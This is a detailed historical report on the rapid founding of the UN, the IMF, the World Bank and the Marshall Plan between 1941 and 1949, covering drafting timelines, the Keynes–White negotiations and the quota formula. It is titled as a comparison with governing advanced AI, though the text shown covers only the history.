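# The rapid creation of international institutions at the end of the Second World War, and whether it could be repeated for advanced AI

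## What was created between 1943 and 1949, and how its speed is measured

Between 1943 and 1949 the governments that fought Germany, Italy and Japan founded many of the international organisations that still deal with war, money, food and health. The best known are the United Nations (UN), the International Monetary Fund (the Fund) and the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (the Bank, now part of the World Bank Group). In 1948 the United States began the Marshall Plan, a programme of aid to Western Europe with its own coordinating organisation in Paris.

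The period's reputation for speed rests largely on two conferences, which were only the middle of a much longer process. Delegates at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, settled the texts of the Fund and the Bank in three weeks of July 1944, and delegates at San Francisco finished the UN Charter in nine weeks of 1945.

### The League, the depression and the alliance

The victors of the First World War had already tried to build a permanent organisation for peace, the League of Nations, which began work in 1920. Its members promised to help any member under attack, but the League had no forces, its Council needed unanimity for almost every substantive decision, and the United States never joined. In 1931 Japan invaded Manchuria, in north-eastern China. League members condemned the conquest, and Japan left the League. In 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia. This time members imposed trade sanctions, but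 these did not cover oil, and members lifted them in 1936 once Italy had won. The League expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland. The expulsion made the League awkward to revive two years later, when the Soviet Union was fighting on the Allied side.

The economic record of the 1930s was as discouraging. An IMF timeline (2004) dates the breakdown of world trade to the Great Depression and treats Japan's move into mineral-rich Manchuria as an attempt to solve a domestic economic problem. Governments raised tariffs and practised competitive depreciation, in which one country lowered the value of its currency to sell more abroad and others responded by doing the same. In 1936 France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a Tripartite Agreement to stop competitive depreciation against one another. It was a modest forerunner of the IMF.

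Raymond Mikesell, an economist who worked on the plans at the US Treasury, describes the lesson American officials drew from all this in his memoir, *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994). They firmly believed that depression, trade restrictions, discriminatory currency arrangements and the unpaid debts of the First World War had all contributed to German and Japanese aggression, and to the failure of other states to resist it together. Mikesell concedes that the causality was ambiguous, but the belief helps explain why officials designed the institutions as they did, whether or not it was correct.

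President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill issued the first joint statement of aims, the Atlantic Charter, on 14 August 1941, while the United States was still neutral. The United Nations' *Origin and Evolution*, the opening part of a yearbook for 1946–47, reprints the full text, which sets out eight principles for the world after the war. The fourth promised all states access to trade and raw materials on equal terms. The fifth called for economic collaboration to improve labour standards and social security, and the eighth anticipated "a wider and permanent system of general security". The Charter created no institutions and set no dates. It mattered because of who issued it. The American Historical Association's *Building a Workable Peace* (1946) argued that it enlisted a neutral country in making a world security system.

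On 1 January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor, 26 governments signed the Declaration by United Nations in Washington. They endorsed the Atlantic Charter, pledged their full resources against the Axis states with which they were at war, and promised not to make a separate peace. Roosevelt had suggested the name "United Nations", which at first referred to this military alliance.

Another 21 governments adhered to the Declaration later, 11 of them between 7 February and 1 March 1945, according to the yearbook. Invitations to the San Francisco conference went only to governments that had signed the Declaration and had declared war on Germany or Japan by 1 March, so the timing suggests that these 11 signed the wartime pledge to gain a place in the peacetime organisation.

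### What the new bodies were for

The UN's first purpose was to keep the peace. Its Security Council had eleven members, five of them permanent, and could order economic sanctions or military action against an aggressor. Each permanent member could veto any decision that was not procedural. Every UN member had one vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly could only discuss questions of peace and security and make recommendations on them.

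The Fund was created to keep exchange rates steady and prevent another round of competitive depreciation. Under the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (U.S. Statutes at Large, 1945), each member declared a value for its currency in gold or US dollars and could propose a change only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium". A member short of foreign currency could buy some from the Fund with its own currency, within limits that depended on its quota, the subscription it paid on joining.

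The Bank made longer loans to rebuild war-damaged countries and develop poorer ones. The Marshall Plan, officially the European Recovery Program, was a temporary programme of American aid. By the end of 1951 the United States had transferred $13.3 billion to Europe, according to the Library of Congress' *For European Recovery*. The recipients coordinated their part of the programme through the organisation in Paris.

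Around these stood eight other bodies and agreements:

- United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), for aid to liberated countries: signature on 9 November 1943.
- Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO): founding conference in May and June 1943, signature of its constitution and start on 16 October 1945.
- International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO): conference from 1 November to 7 December 1944, provisional body from 15 August 1945, permanent body from April 1947.
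- United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO): conference from 1 to 16 November 1945, constitution in force a year later.
- World Health Organization (WHO): signature in July 1946, entry into force in April 1948.
- General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT): signature in October 1947, provisional application from January 1948.
- Organization for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC), the Marshall Plan's body in Paris: first official meeting on 15 April 1948.
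- North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO): signature of its treaty in April 1949, entry into force in August.

Speed varied widely among the institutions in this list. UNRRA's council met the day after 44 governments signed its agreement, while the WHO's constitution took more than twenty months to enter into force after it was signed.

### Where the clock starts and stops

How quickly an institution was created depends on which two dates are used. For the International Monetary Fund, the Bretton Woods conference lasted 21 days, and the Articles of Agreement entered into force 523 days after it ended. But the delegates at Bretton Woods signed a Final Act recording the results. Signing of the Articles themselves began on 27 December 1945, the day they took effect, so on the strictest legal reading the interval between signature and entry into force was zero.

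This report measures speed over four intervals. Drafting runs from the first official draft to the text that delegates accepted. The conference interval runs from opening to signature and falls within the drafting interval, so adding the two would count the conference twice. Ratification runs from signature to entry into force, while governments obtain the consent of their legislatures. For the Fund and the Bank, the count below starts from the Final Act, because the text was complete by then. Start-up runs from entry into force to the start of operations, when the institution first did the work it was created to do, such as a bank making its first loan.

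The start of drafting is the least certain of these dates. Harry Dexter White, who led the American planning at the Treasury, proposed both a stabilisation fund and a bank in a memorandum dated 30 December 1941. Mikesell treats this as the generally accepted beginning, though he reports a colleague's recollection of an earlier outline, from the summer or early autumn. In London, John Maynard Keynes had completed a memorandum on post-war currency policy by 8 September 1941, the date given in the Bank of England's *Approach to U.S.A. on Post-War Financial, Monetary and Trade Policy*. Counting from Keynes's memorandum instead of White's adds 113 days. Counting from publication gives a much shorter figure, about fifteen months, because both governments announced their plans only in April 1943 (Riddle 1943, *Features of the Plans*).

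For the UN Charter, the table starts from an outline of a constitution for a peace organisation that Secretary of State Cordell Hull sent to Roosevelt. The file number on the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* gives the date as 29 December 1943. Hull's special assistant, Leo Pasvolsky, listed related drafts of 11 and 14 August 1943 in a covering note (Pasvolsky, 1943, *The Secretary of State's Special Assistant (Pasvolsky) to the Secretary of State*), but those drafts concerned a four-power declaration and a protocol for the war and the transition after it. Counting from 14 August would add 137 days.

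The Marshall Plan does not fit the scheme well because it began with a speech and its decisive legal act was an American statute. It therefore has a single row, from speech to law, instead of rows for drafting and ratification.

| Institution | Interval | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund and Bank | Drafting | 30 Dec 1941 (White's outline) | 22 July 1944 (Final Act) | 730 + 205 = 935 |
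| Fund and Bank | Conference | 1 July 1944 | 22 July 1944 | 22 − 1 = 21 |
| Fund and Bank | Ratification | 22 July 1944 | 27 Dec 1945 | 365 + 158 = 523 |
| Fund | Start-up | 27 Dec 1945 | 8 May 1947 (first drawing) | 365 + 132 = 497 |
| Bank | Start-up | 27 Dec 1945 | 9 May 1947 (first loan) | 365 + 133 = 498 |
| UN | Drafting | 29 Dec 1943 (Hull's outline) | 26 June 1945 (signature) | 366 + 179 = 545 |
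| UN | Conference | 25 Apr 1945 | 26 June 1945 | 5 + 31 + 26 = 62 |
| UN | Ratification | 26 June 1945 | 24 Oct 1945 | 4 + 31 + 31 + 30 + 24 = 120 |
| UN | Start-up | 24 Oct 1945 | 10 Jan 1946 (first General Assembly) | 7 + 30 + 31 + 10 = 78 |
| Marshall Plan | Speech to law | 5 June 1947 | 3 Apr 1948 | 366 − 63 = 303 |
| Marshall Plan | Paris conference to its report | 12 July 1947 | Sept 1947 | 51 to 80 |
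| Marshall Plan | Start-up | 3 Apr 1948 | 15 Apr 1948 (first OEEC meeting) | 15 − 3 = 12 |

The ratification figures depend on thresholds that the drafters chose. The UN Charter required ratification by the five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories (24 of 46). On 24 October 1945 the Soviet Union, Poland, and the Byelorussian and Ukrainian Soviet republics deposited their ratifications, bringing the count of other signatories to exactly 24. Canada, India, Australia and Mexico had still not deposited theirs, and Belgium was the last to do so, on 27 December. If the Charter had required every signatory to ratify, it would have taken 184 days to enter into force instead of 120.

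A deadline shaped the Fund's 523 days, so they are a better guide to when governments had to finish than to how long the work would otherwise have taken. The Articles could come into force only once governments holding 65 per cent of the quotas had accepted them. They also required the United States to return the signatories' small advance payments if this had not happened by 31 December 1945. The Articles came into force four days before that date. A note to them in the U.S. Statutes at Large lists acceptances by 33 governments. The earliest, Ethiopia's, is dated 12 December 1945, and 19 are dated 26 or 27 December.

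The UN and the financial institutions differed in how they started up. On the day they signed the Charter, the San Francisco delegates signed an agreement on interim arrangements that took effect immediately. It created a Preparatory Commission, which first met the next day. From August, an executive committee of fourteen governments worked in London on agendas, rules of procedure and the structure of the secretariat; its ten subcommittees finished in seven weeks. Much of the preparation took place during ratification, so the General Assembly could open 78 days after the Charter took effect.

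The Fund's Articles put the equivalent steps one after another. Each member appointed a governor only after the Articles entered into force, and the United States, as the member with the largest quota, could call the first meeting only after that. The meeting took place at Savannah, Georgia, in March 1946. The Fund also had to ask members for the par values of their currencies. Members had 30 days to reply, and either side had up to 90 days to object. The Fund could not sell currency until members with 65 per cent of the quotas had become eligible to buy. An IMF chronology (1998) dates the start of operations to 1 March 1947 and the first drawing, of $25 million by France, to 8 May. Full operation took longer because, in Mikesell's judgement, it depended on Europe's recovery after the Marshall Plan.

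The Bank had the longest gap between opening and operating. It opened on 25 June 1946, 180 days after its agreement entered into force, with 30 or 40 staff on one floor of a Washington office building. Its first president, Eugene Meyer, resigned that December with no clear successor, and its vice-president died in January. World Bank (2017) dates "the start of true operations" to the election of John McCloy as president in February 1947. France had asked for $500 million and received half in a loan signed on 9 May. Richard Demuth, then an assistant to the vice-president, remembered that nobody had known what to ask a borrower.

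Drafting, ratification and start-up took 935 + 523 + 497 = 1,955 days for the Fund, or about five years and four months from White's outline to the first drawing. The Bank took one day more. The 21 days at Bretton Woods were roughly 1 per cent of either total. For the UN, the same stages took 545 + 120 + 78 = 743 days, just over two years, and the San Francisco conference accounted for about 8 per cent of that time.

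Only the Marshall Plan took less than a year, at 303 + 12 = 315 days, although the OEEC first met before Congress had appropriated the money. American aid did not have to wait for dozens of states to ratify a charter. The slower institutions also helped the Plan. Demuth argued in 1961 that the Bank's 1947 loans had allowed time to prepare it.

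## How the Monetary Fund and the World Bank were negotiated

Before the Bretton Woods conference opened, officials in London and Washington wrote two rival plans, debated them and agreed on most of a common text for the Fund. The Americans prevailed on the points that most affected their own money.

### Keynes's clearing union

Keynes's plan began as an answer to German propaganda. According to Mikesell, Britain's Ministry of Information asked him in November 1940 to respond to the "New Order", a scheme for post-war finance under German domination. His draft of September 1941 circulated inside the British Treasury. Ministers received a fourth version on 11 February 1942 (reprinted in IMF 1996).

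Keynes proposed an International Clearing Union that would act as a bank for countries. Each central bank would hold an account there in a new currency called bancor. If Britain bought $100 million more from the United States than it sold there, the Union would subtract that sum from Britain's account and add it to America's. Members would not have to deposit anything first. They could only transfer bancor to one another, so the Union could never run out of it. The Spectator (1944) explained that one country's overdraft necessarily produced equal credits for others.

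A country's quota limited its overdraft. Keynes suggested setting the quota equal to average yearly imports plus exports over three pre-war years, or to some fraction of that sum. The Union's governing board gained more say as a country went deeper into debt:

- Without the board's permission, a country could not increase its overdraft by more than a quarter of its quota in a year.
- Once its overdraft had averaged more than a quarter of its quota for a year, it could devalue its currency by up to 5 per cent without asking.
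- Before letting the overdraft pass half the quota, the board could require a devaluation, controls on capital leaving the country and the surrender of some gold.
- If the overdraft averaged more than three-quarters of the quota for a year, the board could ask for measures to reduce it.

Creditors had no ceiling on their balances, but they paid the same charges as debtors. A country with a quota of $400 million and an average balance of $300 million, whether borrowed or earned, would pay 1 per cent on the $200 million above a quarter of its quota and a further 1 per cent on the $100 million above half, or $3 million a year in all. Keynes did not think the charges essential, but he wanted creditors to share the adjustment instead of leaving debtors, already the weaker party, to make all of it by cutting their imports.

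He attempted so much at once because, according to a version of the plan in the U.S. State Department's diplomatic papers, he doubted that governments would ever complete a comprehensive scheme except through "a single act of creation". He expected victory to supply the necessary unity of purpose.

### White's fund of gold and currencies

White finished his first complete draft in March 1942 without having seen Keynes's. Members of his proposed fund would borrow from a pool of their own contributions. A country that subscribed $25 million in gold and $75 million in its own currency and government securities could draw $75 million of other countries' currencies. Its net credit would be $50 million, after subtracting the gold it had paid in. White put the pool at about $5 billion.

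The Bank of England's history of the period notes that Keynes and White both wanted governments to decide the supply of international money, instead of leaving it to accidents such as progress in gold mining. But under White's plan, members settled their balances with each country separately. A member of Keynes's union could use a surplus with France to offset a deficit with the United States, because it had a single account for all its trade. A member of White's fund drew dollars to settle with the United States and francs to settle with France, and France did not have to change francs into dollars. A country with an overall surplus might therefore still have to borrow.

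White's draft would also have given the fund and the bank sweeping powers that the final agreements left out. The fund could have disapproved of members' monetary, banking and price policies, and members would have had to start reducing their trade barriers within a year of joining. Changing an exchange rate would have required three-quarters of the votes, and the United States expected to hold more than a quarter, so it could have blocked any change. The bank could have issued its own notes, financed a raw materials corporation and paid for food relief. Mikesell found this range of powers astounding, and he noticed that White was never reluctant to seek power within the government.

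Much of the revision took place inside the American government. In May 1942 a cabinet committee created an American Technical Committee, chaired by White, which handled the debate within the administration and the negotiations abroad. White readily dropped provisions that intruded on other departments' responsibilities, though not all at once. His April 1943 draft for the Bank still included the notes and the raw-materials corporation, and the July 1943 draft for the Fund still required three-quarters of the votes to change an exchange rate. The other departments in turn accepted his basic scheme, partly because the Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, had a special relationship with Roosevelt, and partly because they had no other plan to consider until early 1943. Some American officials were open to the British approach once they knew of it. *International Adjustment of Exchange Rates*,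 a memorandum in the papers of Federal Reserve Board chairman Marriner Eccles, recommended an international institution that could be either a fund or a clearing union.

### What a creditor stood to lose

The main American objection to Keynes's union was the size of the credit that the United States might have to give. World trade, counting exports and imports, averaged about $50 billion a year in 1937 and 1938. Keynes suggested initial quotas of about 75 per cent of pre-war trade, and the Americans worked out the worst case:

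- Total quotas: 0.75 × $50 billion = about $38 billion.
- American quota: about $8 billion.
- Largest possible American credit: $38 billion − $8 billion = $30 billion.

The total would have reached that figure only if every other country had joined, used its full overdraft and left the United States holding all the matching credits. Americans would then have supplied $30 billion more than they received, in exchange for only bancor. Because quotas were also to grow with trade, one Treasury critic calculated that the United States might have to provide $75 billion or more within a decade. A colleague used Iceland to make the same point. If its economy produced $100 million a year and all members' quotas came to $30 billion, Iceland could in principle have to lend the others nearly 300 times its annual output.

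Under White's plan, a creditor country's exposure was limited to its subscription to the fund. He wanted an American quota of $2.5 billion to $3 billion because the Treasury already held about that much in its Exchange Stabilization Fund and could contribute it without an appropriation from Congress. The United States eventually took a quota of $2.75 billion, about one-eleventh of its largest possible exposure under Keynes's plan.

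The union's defenders replied that the worst case was unrealistic. Canada and Latin America would have surpluses too, the United States could use its own policies to reduce its surplus, and the governing board could restrain debtors once they passed half their quotas. British and American officials also tried to cap how much bancor a creditor had to accept, but they found no workable formula because confidence in bancor would weaken as a large creditor approached its cap. The replies made $30 billion look unlikely but did not lower the legal maximum. American officials thought Congress and the banks would reject the clearing principle anyway.

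Under White's plan, unlike the clearing union, the fund could run short of dollars if most members wanted them at once. By early 1943 his drafts contained a scarce-currency clause, which let members discriminate against a country once the fund had declared its currency scarce. This was a real concession by the United States. Its negotiators had made an end to trade discrimination one of their main demands, and they were now accepting that a persistent creditor might lose export markets. White defended the clause by insisting that the fund would never have to declare the dollar scarce, but he did not explain how it would avoid doing so.

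The Spectator (1978) described the clause as the major concession Keynes won. According to Mikesell's dates, however, the clause was in the American draft before formal talks with the British opened in the spring of 1943, which suggests a different origin.

### From two plans to one text

Governments exchanged the plans privately for months before publishing them. Keynes's collected writings, which reprint the *Joint Statement by Experts on the Establishment of an International Monetary Fund*, list a draft sent to White on 28 August 1942 and another of 9 November, after discussions with the Dominions. On 24 February 1943, Britain's deputy prime minister, Clement Attlee (1943), reported in *Attlee to Commonwealth Government* that Britain was also sending the plan to the Soviet and Chinese governments and would show it confidentially to the European governments in London.

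Newspaper reports hastened the publication of the American and British plans. American papers described both on 9 March 1943, and the US Treasury released White's on 7 April. Mikesell dates the British plan's publication to 8 April, but Hansard (1943) records the chancellor telling the Commons that day that members had had the paper since 7 April.

Experts from nineteen countries met in Washington in June 1943 to discuss the two plans and a Canadian variant of White's, but they did not try to agree on a proposal. Later that month British and American officials decided to write a joint statement of principles. They became the drafting group, the few officials who settle most of a text before the wider conference sees it. The Canadians often mediated. Most of the other industrial countries had only governments in exile, which had little influence.

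Keynes led the British side through nine meetings between 15 September and 9 October. By then he had given up the clearing union and was trying to bring parts of it into White's fund. White's drafts included a unit of account called unitas, and Keynes proposed letting members draw unitas and requiring everyone to accept it in payment. White objected that the United States would again have to supply dollars for everybody's drawings, far beyond its own subscription. They agreed to drop unitas.

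The dispute over the conditions for borrowing was harder. Because members paid for foreign currency with their own, borrowing increased the Fund's holdings of the borrower's currency. If a country paid a quarter of its quota in gold, the Fund would start with holdings of that country's currency equal to 75 per cent of the quota. Keynes wanted members to be free to draw 25 per cent of their quotas each year until these holdings reached 200 per cent of quota. White wanted the Fund to be able to refuse a country that was living beyond its means.

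On 8 October the Americans accepted Keynes's limits on the amounts, but kept a power to suspend a member, after six months' to a year's notice, if its borrowing was delaying a return to balance. Keynes asked for a promise that the Fund would give no notice until its holdings passed 166 per cent, and White refused. The draft also required each borrower to state that it needed the currency for payments consistent with the Fund's purposes, but left unclear whether the Fund could challenge the statement. The Articles of Agreement kept this ambiguity, which probably made agreement easier because Keynes could present borrowing as a right and White could present it as conditional.

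The British accepted the American proposal that each member pay in gold a quarter of its quota or a tenth of its net gold and dollar holdings, whichever was smaller. White had originally allowed members one year to end exchange controls, but he agreed to a transition period in the new text. He also retreated from his first rules on exchange rates, which foreign delegates had refused to accept.

After six more months of letters, cables and embassy talks, the governments published the Joint Statement on 21 April 1944. Its purposes included high employment as well as stable exchange rates, according to Van Dormael's summary in *The Joint Statement of Principles*. Three days later, Eccles described the proposal as the work of experts from 34 nations (*Statement for the Press*, 1944), though the British and Americans had negotiated almost all of it. When a member of Parliament asked who the British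 experts were, the chancellor answered that they were Keynes and a group of government officials (Hansard, 1944).

Because the statement was presented as the work of experts, officials could settle its substance before any government had to approve it. The Commons debated a motion, recorded in Hansard, that the statement was "a suitable foundation for further international consultation". An American briefing paper, *Outline of Principal Points To Be Covered in Discussion*, acknowledged that although no government had formally committed itself, in practice they all had, except that Congress could still refuse.

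### Atlantic City and the Bank

The Joint Statement did not cover the Bank, which British and American negotiators had discussed for only one day in the autumn of 1943. They covered the Bank in the second half of June 1944 at a preparatory meeting in Atlantic City, New Jersey, where officials from sixteen countries joined the Americans.

Keynes arrived with a draft that the British and other delegations had written while crossing the Atlantic. Under this "Boat Draft", the Bank would mainly guarantee loans by private investors. Governments would promise the Bank's capital, but the Bank could call on 80 per cent of it only to cover its own debts and guarantees. If the capital were $10 billion, governments would pay in at most $2 billion for lending. The Americans accepted the arrangement.

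Britain had earlier asked for a bank half the size the Americans proposed. Keynes did not expect Britain to borrow from it, so he saw it chiefly as a claim on British gold and sterling. At Atlantic City, delegates still disagreed over whether the Bank should finance only specific projects or general reconstruction as well. They later agreed that it would finance specific projects "except in special circumstances", which left room for other loans.

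Schuler and Canning published the papers of the Atlantic City meeting in *Just Before Bretton Woods*. Their publisher suggests that the Bank might never have existed without the draft agreed there. Mikesell recalled, less dramatically, that serious argument had already ended once the more extravagant powers White proposed were removed. Both accounts imply that the plan for the Bank would have been in much worse shape at Bretton Woods without the two weeks in Atlantic City.

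Delegations also proposed some seventy amendments to the text on the Fund, and US Treasury economists spent much of the meeting writing memoranda against them. Mikesell admits that the economists were more interested in criticising other countries' proposals than in looking for their merits.

### Fitting a formula to a ranking

A member's quota determined its subscription, borrowing limit and votes, and governments also treated it as a measure of national prestige. In mid-April 1943 White asked Mikesell for a formula that would calculate quotas from national income, gold and dollar holdings and foreign trade. He also told Mikesell what the formula should produce: about $2.9 billion for the United States, about half that for Britain and its colonies, a little less than Britain for the Soviet Union, somewhat less again for China, and about $10 billion in total. White said he did not care where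 France ranked. Roosevelt and his secretary of state had already agreed on this ranking of the four main allies.

Mikesell tried dozens of combinations over four days and arrived at this formula:

Quota = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

Here Y is national income, R is gold and dollar holdings, M is average imports, V is the largest variation in exports and X is average exports.

Mikesell estimated China's national income at $12 billion, and 2 per cent of that is $240 million. The other terms and the export multiplier raised the quota to $350 million. More than two-thirds of the quota therefore came from a rough estimate of national income. Only the United States and Britain had official national income figures. Mikesell estimated the rest from wage rates, family spending and tax data, and he admits taking "a certain amount of freedom" to reach the quotas White wanted.

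Even then the formula did not produce the whole ranking. It gave the Soviet Union $763 million, far below Britain's $1.3 billion. France would have received $700 million to $800 million, about twice as much as China, and Mikesell could find no plausible income figure that would lower France's quota. His memorandum of June 1943 left France out. In January 1944 the Treasury circulated a list that raised China's quota to $600 million. The formula could not justify this increase. An extra $1 billion of national income added at most $20 million to a quota, so with the other data unchanged, China's income would have had to be more than twice the estimate.

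| Country | Formula, 1943 ($ million) | Treasury list, January 1944 | Quota Committee, July 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 763 | 900 | 1,200 |
| China | 350 | 600 | 550 |
| France | 700–800 | 500 | 450 |

At Bretton Woods, White told Mikesell to keep the quota formula secret, although copies were already circulating. More than half the delegates present at the Quota Committee objected to their countries' figures, and several demanded to know how the Americans had calculated them. Mikesell gave what he calls a rambling twenty-minute seminar, which he tried to make sound scientific. After a long silence, Louis Rasminsky of Canada, who had agreed beforehand to support the Americans, said he was satisfied and moved to accept the list.

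Pierre Mendès-France, the head of the French delegation, later demanded that Mikesell explain why France ranked below China. Morgenthau told him that Roosevelt had promised China fourth place, which made him angrier. The Americans also treated the Soviet quota as a political question. According to minutes that the Bretton Woods Committee quotes, one member of the American delegation argued that "Russia is necessary to winning the war" and wanted it to have about a tenth of the quotas. The eventual Soviet share was nearly 14 per cent.

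Smaller countries got minor corrections if they brought better statistics, while the larger ones took their complaints to White or to the British. Australia, France, India and Iran still had reservations on the record when the conference closed. Mikesell thought the secrecy was a mistake, because delegates would have provided better data and been less mistrustful if the formula had been open. He also thought it illogical to use one quota for votes, subscriptions and borrowing. Separate scales would have been fairer, but the 44 delegations would then have had three sets of numbers to argue over.

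### Three weeks in New Hampshire

The conference divided its work among three commissions. White chaired the one on the Fund, Keynes the one on the Bank, and Eduardo Suárez of Mexico a smaller one on other kinds of financial cooperation. White's commission had four committees, which dealt with the Fund's purposes and quotas, its operations, its management and its legal status.

According to the preface to *The Bretton Woods Transcripts* (Schuler and Rosenberg, 2012), the 44 delegations had 178 delegates, or about four each. (The publisher's note to Goodman and Schuler's *Bretton Woods* gives a figure of 730 delegates, which presumably includes staff.) The United States had 12 delegates and 33 technical advisers, and all 39 members of the secretariat were American. The four committees on the Fund all met on 4, 5, 6 and 8 July, so a delegation of average size that sent one person to each had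 nobody left to work on the Bank.

American technicians controlled the drafting. Some belonged to the secretariat and others advised the US delegation, but in Mikesell's experience the distinction made no practical difference. They could keep a proposal out of the text if it conflicted with what Washington and London had agreed. Mikesell calls the commissions and committees "a facade of democratic procedure", but he does not think an open negotiation would have worked, because 44 delegations could not have settled dozens of technical questions and written two complex charters in three weeks.

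Delegates had little time to read what they were accepting. At its last meeting, on 19 July, White's commission was still dealing with the number of executive directors and the rules for repaying the Fund. Keynes's commission assigned its committees only on 11 July and held its final meeting on the afternoon of 21 July, the day before the signing, so delegates had about a day to study the finished text on the Bank. Keynes ran brisk meetings, putting matters to a quick vote or sending them to committees before discussion could spread.

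The Soviet delegation refused to subscribe more than $900 million to the Bank, although it had demanded a quota of $1,200 million in the Fund. To keep the planned total of $8.8 billion, the United States raised its subscription from $2,750 million to $3,175 million, and Canada and China also offered more. At the closing session Morgenthau announced that the Soviet Union had just agreed to subscribe $1,200 million after all, which raised the total to $9.1 billion.

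Delegates signed a text they had barely read, but the risk was limited. In July, The Spectator (1944) noted that the conference had been one of experts who could not bind their governments, and that legislatures still had to ratify the results.

The delegates also saved time by leaving difficult questions open. They did not decide where the Fund and the Bank would be based. The Articles of the Fund required the executive directors to function "in continuous session" but to meet only as often as business required. Keynes could therefore still hope for part-time directors, while White could plan for full-time ones. India and other countries with large sterling balances from the war wanted to be able to spend them anywhere after the transition period. Britain would allow this only for newly earned sterling, and the Fund's rules did not resolve the problem of the old balances. Governments settled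 the location and the directors' role at the Savannah meeting. By then the Americans no longer needed anybody's signature, and they largely announced their decisions.

### What the transcripts add

In his 1994 memoir, Mikesell called the records of the debates sketchy and incomplete. The US Treasury library held a fuller record. Schuler, a Treasury economist, came across the volumes while looking through uncatalogued material, according to Central Banking's *Bretton Woods transcripts reveal global discord that still resonates today*. The published edition is 822 pages long, according to Economics One's *A Monetary Historian's Delight* (2012).

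The transcripts show more participation than Mikesell's account suggests. According to their preface, about half the countries participated actively, and about a fifth of the delegates made 80 per cent of the substantive contributions. The active speakers included three Indians and delegates from Belgium, Cuba, New Zealand and Norway. When the Soviet delegation opposed letting migrants freely send modest sums home to their families, China made the most eloquent case for keeping that freedom, and it stayed.

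The small delegations usually lost on larger questions. The conference rejected Egypt's proposal to give regions such as the Middle East their own executive directors. It also turned down requests for larger quotas and smaller gold payments, and an Australian resolution for an international agreement to maintain high employment. The Soviet Union tried to avoid having to report its gold holdings, but Britain and the United States both opposed this and the attempt failed. Mikesell was therefore right about who controlled the outcome on the main issues, though "facade" is too dismissive of the debate.

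The transcripts cover the Fund much more fully than the Bank. They include only one of the nine meetings of Keynes's commission on the Bank and none of its committees' meetings. These gaps matter for the main dispute among historians, which is over who shaped the result.

### American design or wider negotiation

Benn Steil's *The Battle of Bretton Woods* (2013) presents the conference as a struggle between White and Keynes in which the United States used Britain's financial dependence to impose an American design. Much of the evidence about the Fund fits this reading. The United States held almost 60 per cent of the world's monetary gold, and Britain needed American money during and after the war. In return for wartime aid, Britain had already made a commitment against trade discrimination, which Keynes was reluctant to give. White was considering the dollar's role by March 1942, when he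 predicted, in a passage the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, that some countries would oppose the dollar as an international unit of account for reasons of prestige or expected loss. According to Federal Reserve History's *Creation of the Bretton Woods System*, members of the eventual system kept their currencies within 1 per cent of a fixed rate against the dollar, and the dollar had a fixed price in gold.

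The IMF's 1998 profile of White agrees that his plan prevailed because of American power, not because he was intellectually superior to Keynes. A 2002 paper, *Why White, Not Keynes?*, adds that White was more committed than Keynes to rules that applied to all countries alike, and put more weight on monetary discipline. These convictions help explain the terms he insisted on. Britain still won the transition period, more freedom over exchange rates and much of the structure of the Bank.

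Eric Helleiner argues in *Forgotten Foundations of Bretton Woods* (2014) that officials from Latin America, China and India also helped shape the provisions on development, and he traces American ideas about development lending to earlier cooperation with Latin America. Mikesell's memoir supports part of this. White and his staff had played an important role in preparing an Inter-American Bank, which Roosevelt proposed to Congress in December 1940. In January 1942 White suggested presenting his stabilisation fund to a conference of American republics in Rio de Janeiro. At Bretton Woods the Latin American countries argued that poorer members should contribute less capital to the Bank, and won lower subscriptions.

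The same memoir also contains the best evidence that these countries had limited influence. Mikesell recalls few cases in which anyone but the Americans and the British changed the final outcome. He adds that the Bank's Articles did not explicitly provide for lending to support economic and social development, and that the Bank took more than twenty years to become a development institution. But he worked for White and spent the conference working on Fund quotas, so he was not well placed to notice influence on the Bank that came through other channels.

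Steil's account is more convincing on the Fund, whose quotas, limit on American liability and borrowing conditions all followed American priorities. Helleiner's is stronger on the Bank, which originated partly in plans for Latin America. It is harder to establish how much the delegates from poorer countries changed the Bank's text at Bretton Woods, because most of the meetings where they could have done so are missing from the transcripts.

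## How the United Nations Charter was negotiated

American officials began planning a peace organisation in December 1939, two years before White proposed the Fund and the Bank. By the end of September 1944 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had agreed on most of its structure. Fifty states then spent nine weeks amending the text at San Francisco, where the smaller delegations won more than they had at Bretton Woods but failed to limit the veto.

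### Committees in the State Department

Leo Pasvolsky, an economist and Hull's special assistant, wrote the memorandum that led Hull to create an Advisory Committee on Problems of Foreign Relations on 27 December 1939. Sumner Welles, the under-secretary of state, chaired it. According to the notes to *The Master, the Maverick, and the Machine* (2009), a study of three wartime planners, the committee's tasks included planning how the United States would cope with a German victory, which it stopped doing early in 1941. By then the committee had more or less stopped functioning. In February 1941 Hull put Pasvolsky in charge of a new research unit, the Division of Special Research. A year later Hull set up a larger Advisory Committee on Postwar Foreign Policy.

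The full committee disbanded after four sessions. Its subcommittees on political problems, economic reconstruction, territory, law and international organisation did the substantive work. The subcommittee on international organisation went through the League's Covenant article by article, deciding what to keep. Its minutes for 26 March 1943 are numbered 33.

The department had few researchers of its own at first, so it used papers from the Council on Foreign Relations, a private institute in New York. The Council produced them through a programme called the War and Peace Studies, and Pasvolsky regularly attended the programme's economic and financial group. Santoro divides the papers into two batches. The first runs from the fall of France to Pearl Harbor, when the programme's original aim was to prepare for a peace that the European powers would negotiate. The second begins at the end of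 1941 and deals with reordering the economy and society after the war. Some of the early studies therefore prepared for a peace that never came, but their writers had been at work for well over a year when the United States entered the war.

The planners quarrelled mainly over regional bodies. Welles wanted them beneath a world council, while Hull and Pasvolsky wanted one worldwide organisation. In the spring of 1943 Hull formed a small Informal Agenda Group, which included Pasvolsky, to push Welles aside, and Welles left the department that September after a scandal about his private life. He later described the whole effort as "a story of endless bickering". Roosevelt had also come to think that Americans would never join an organisation based on a Council of Europe or a Council of Asia. The American government had thus settled on the worldwide design before the four powers exchanged their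 plans.

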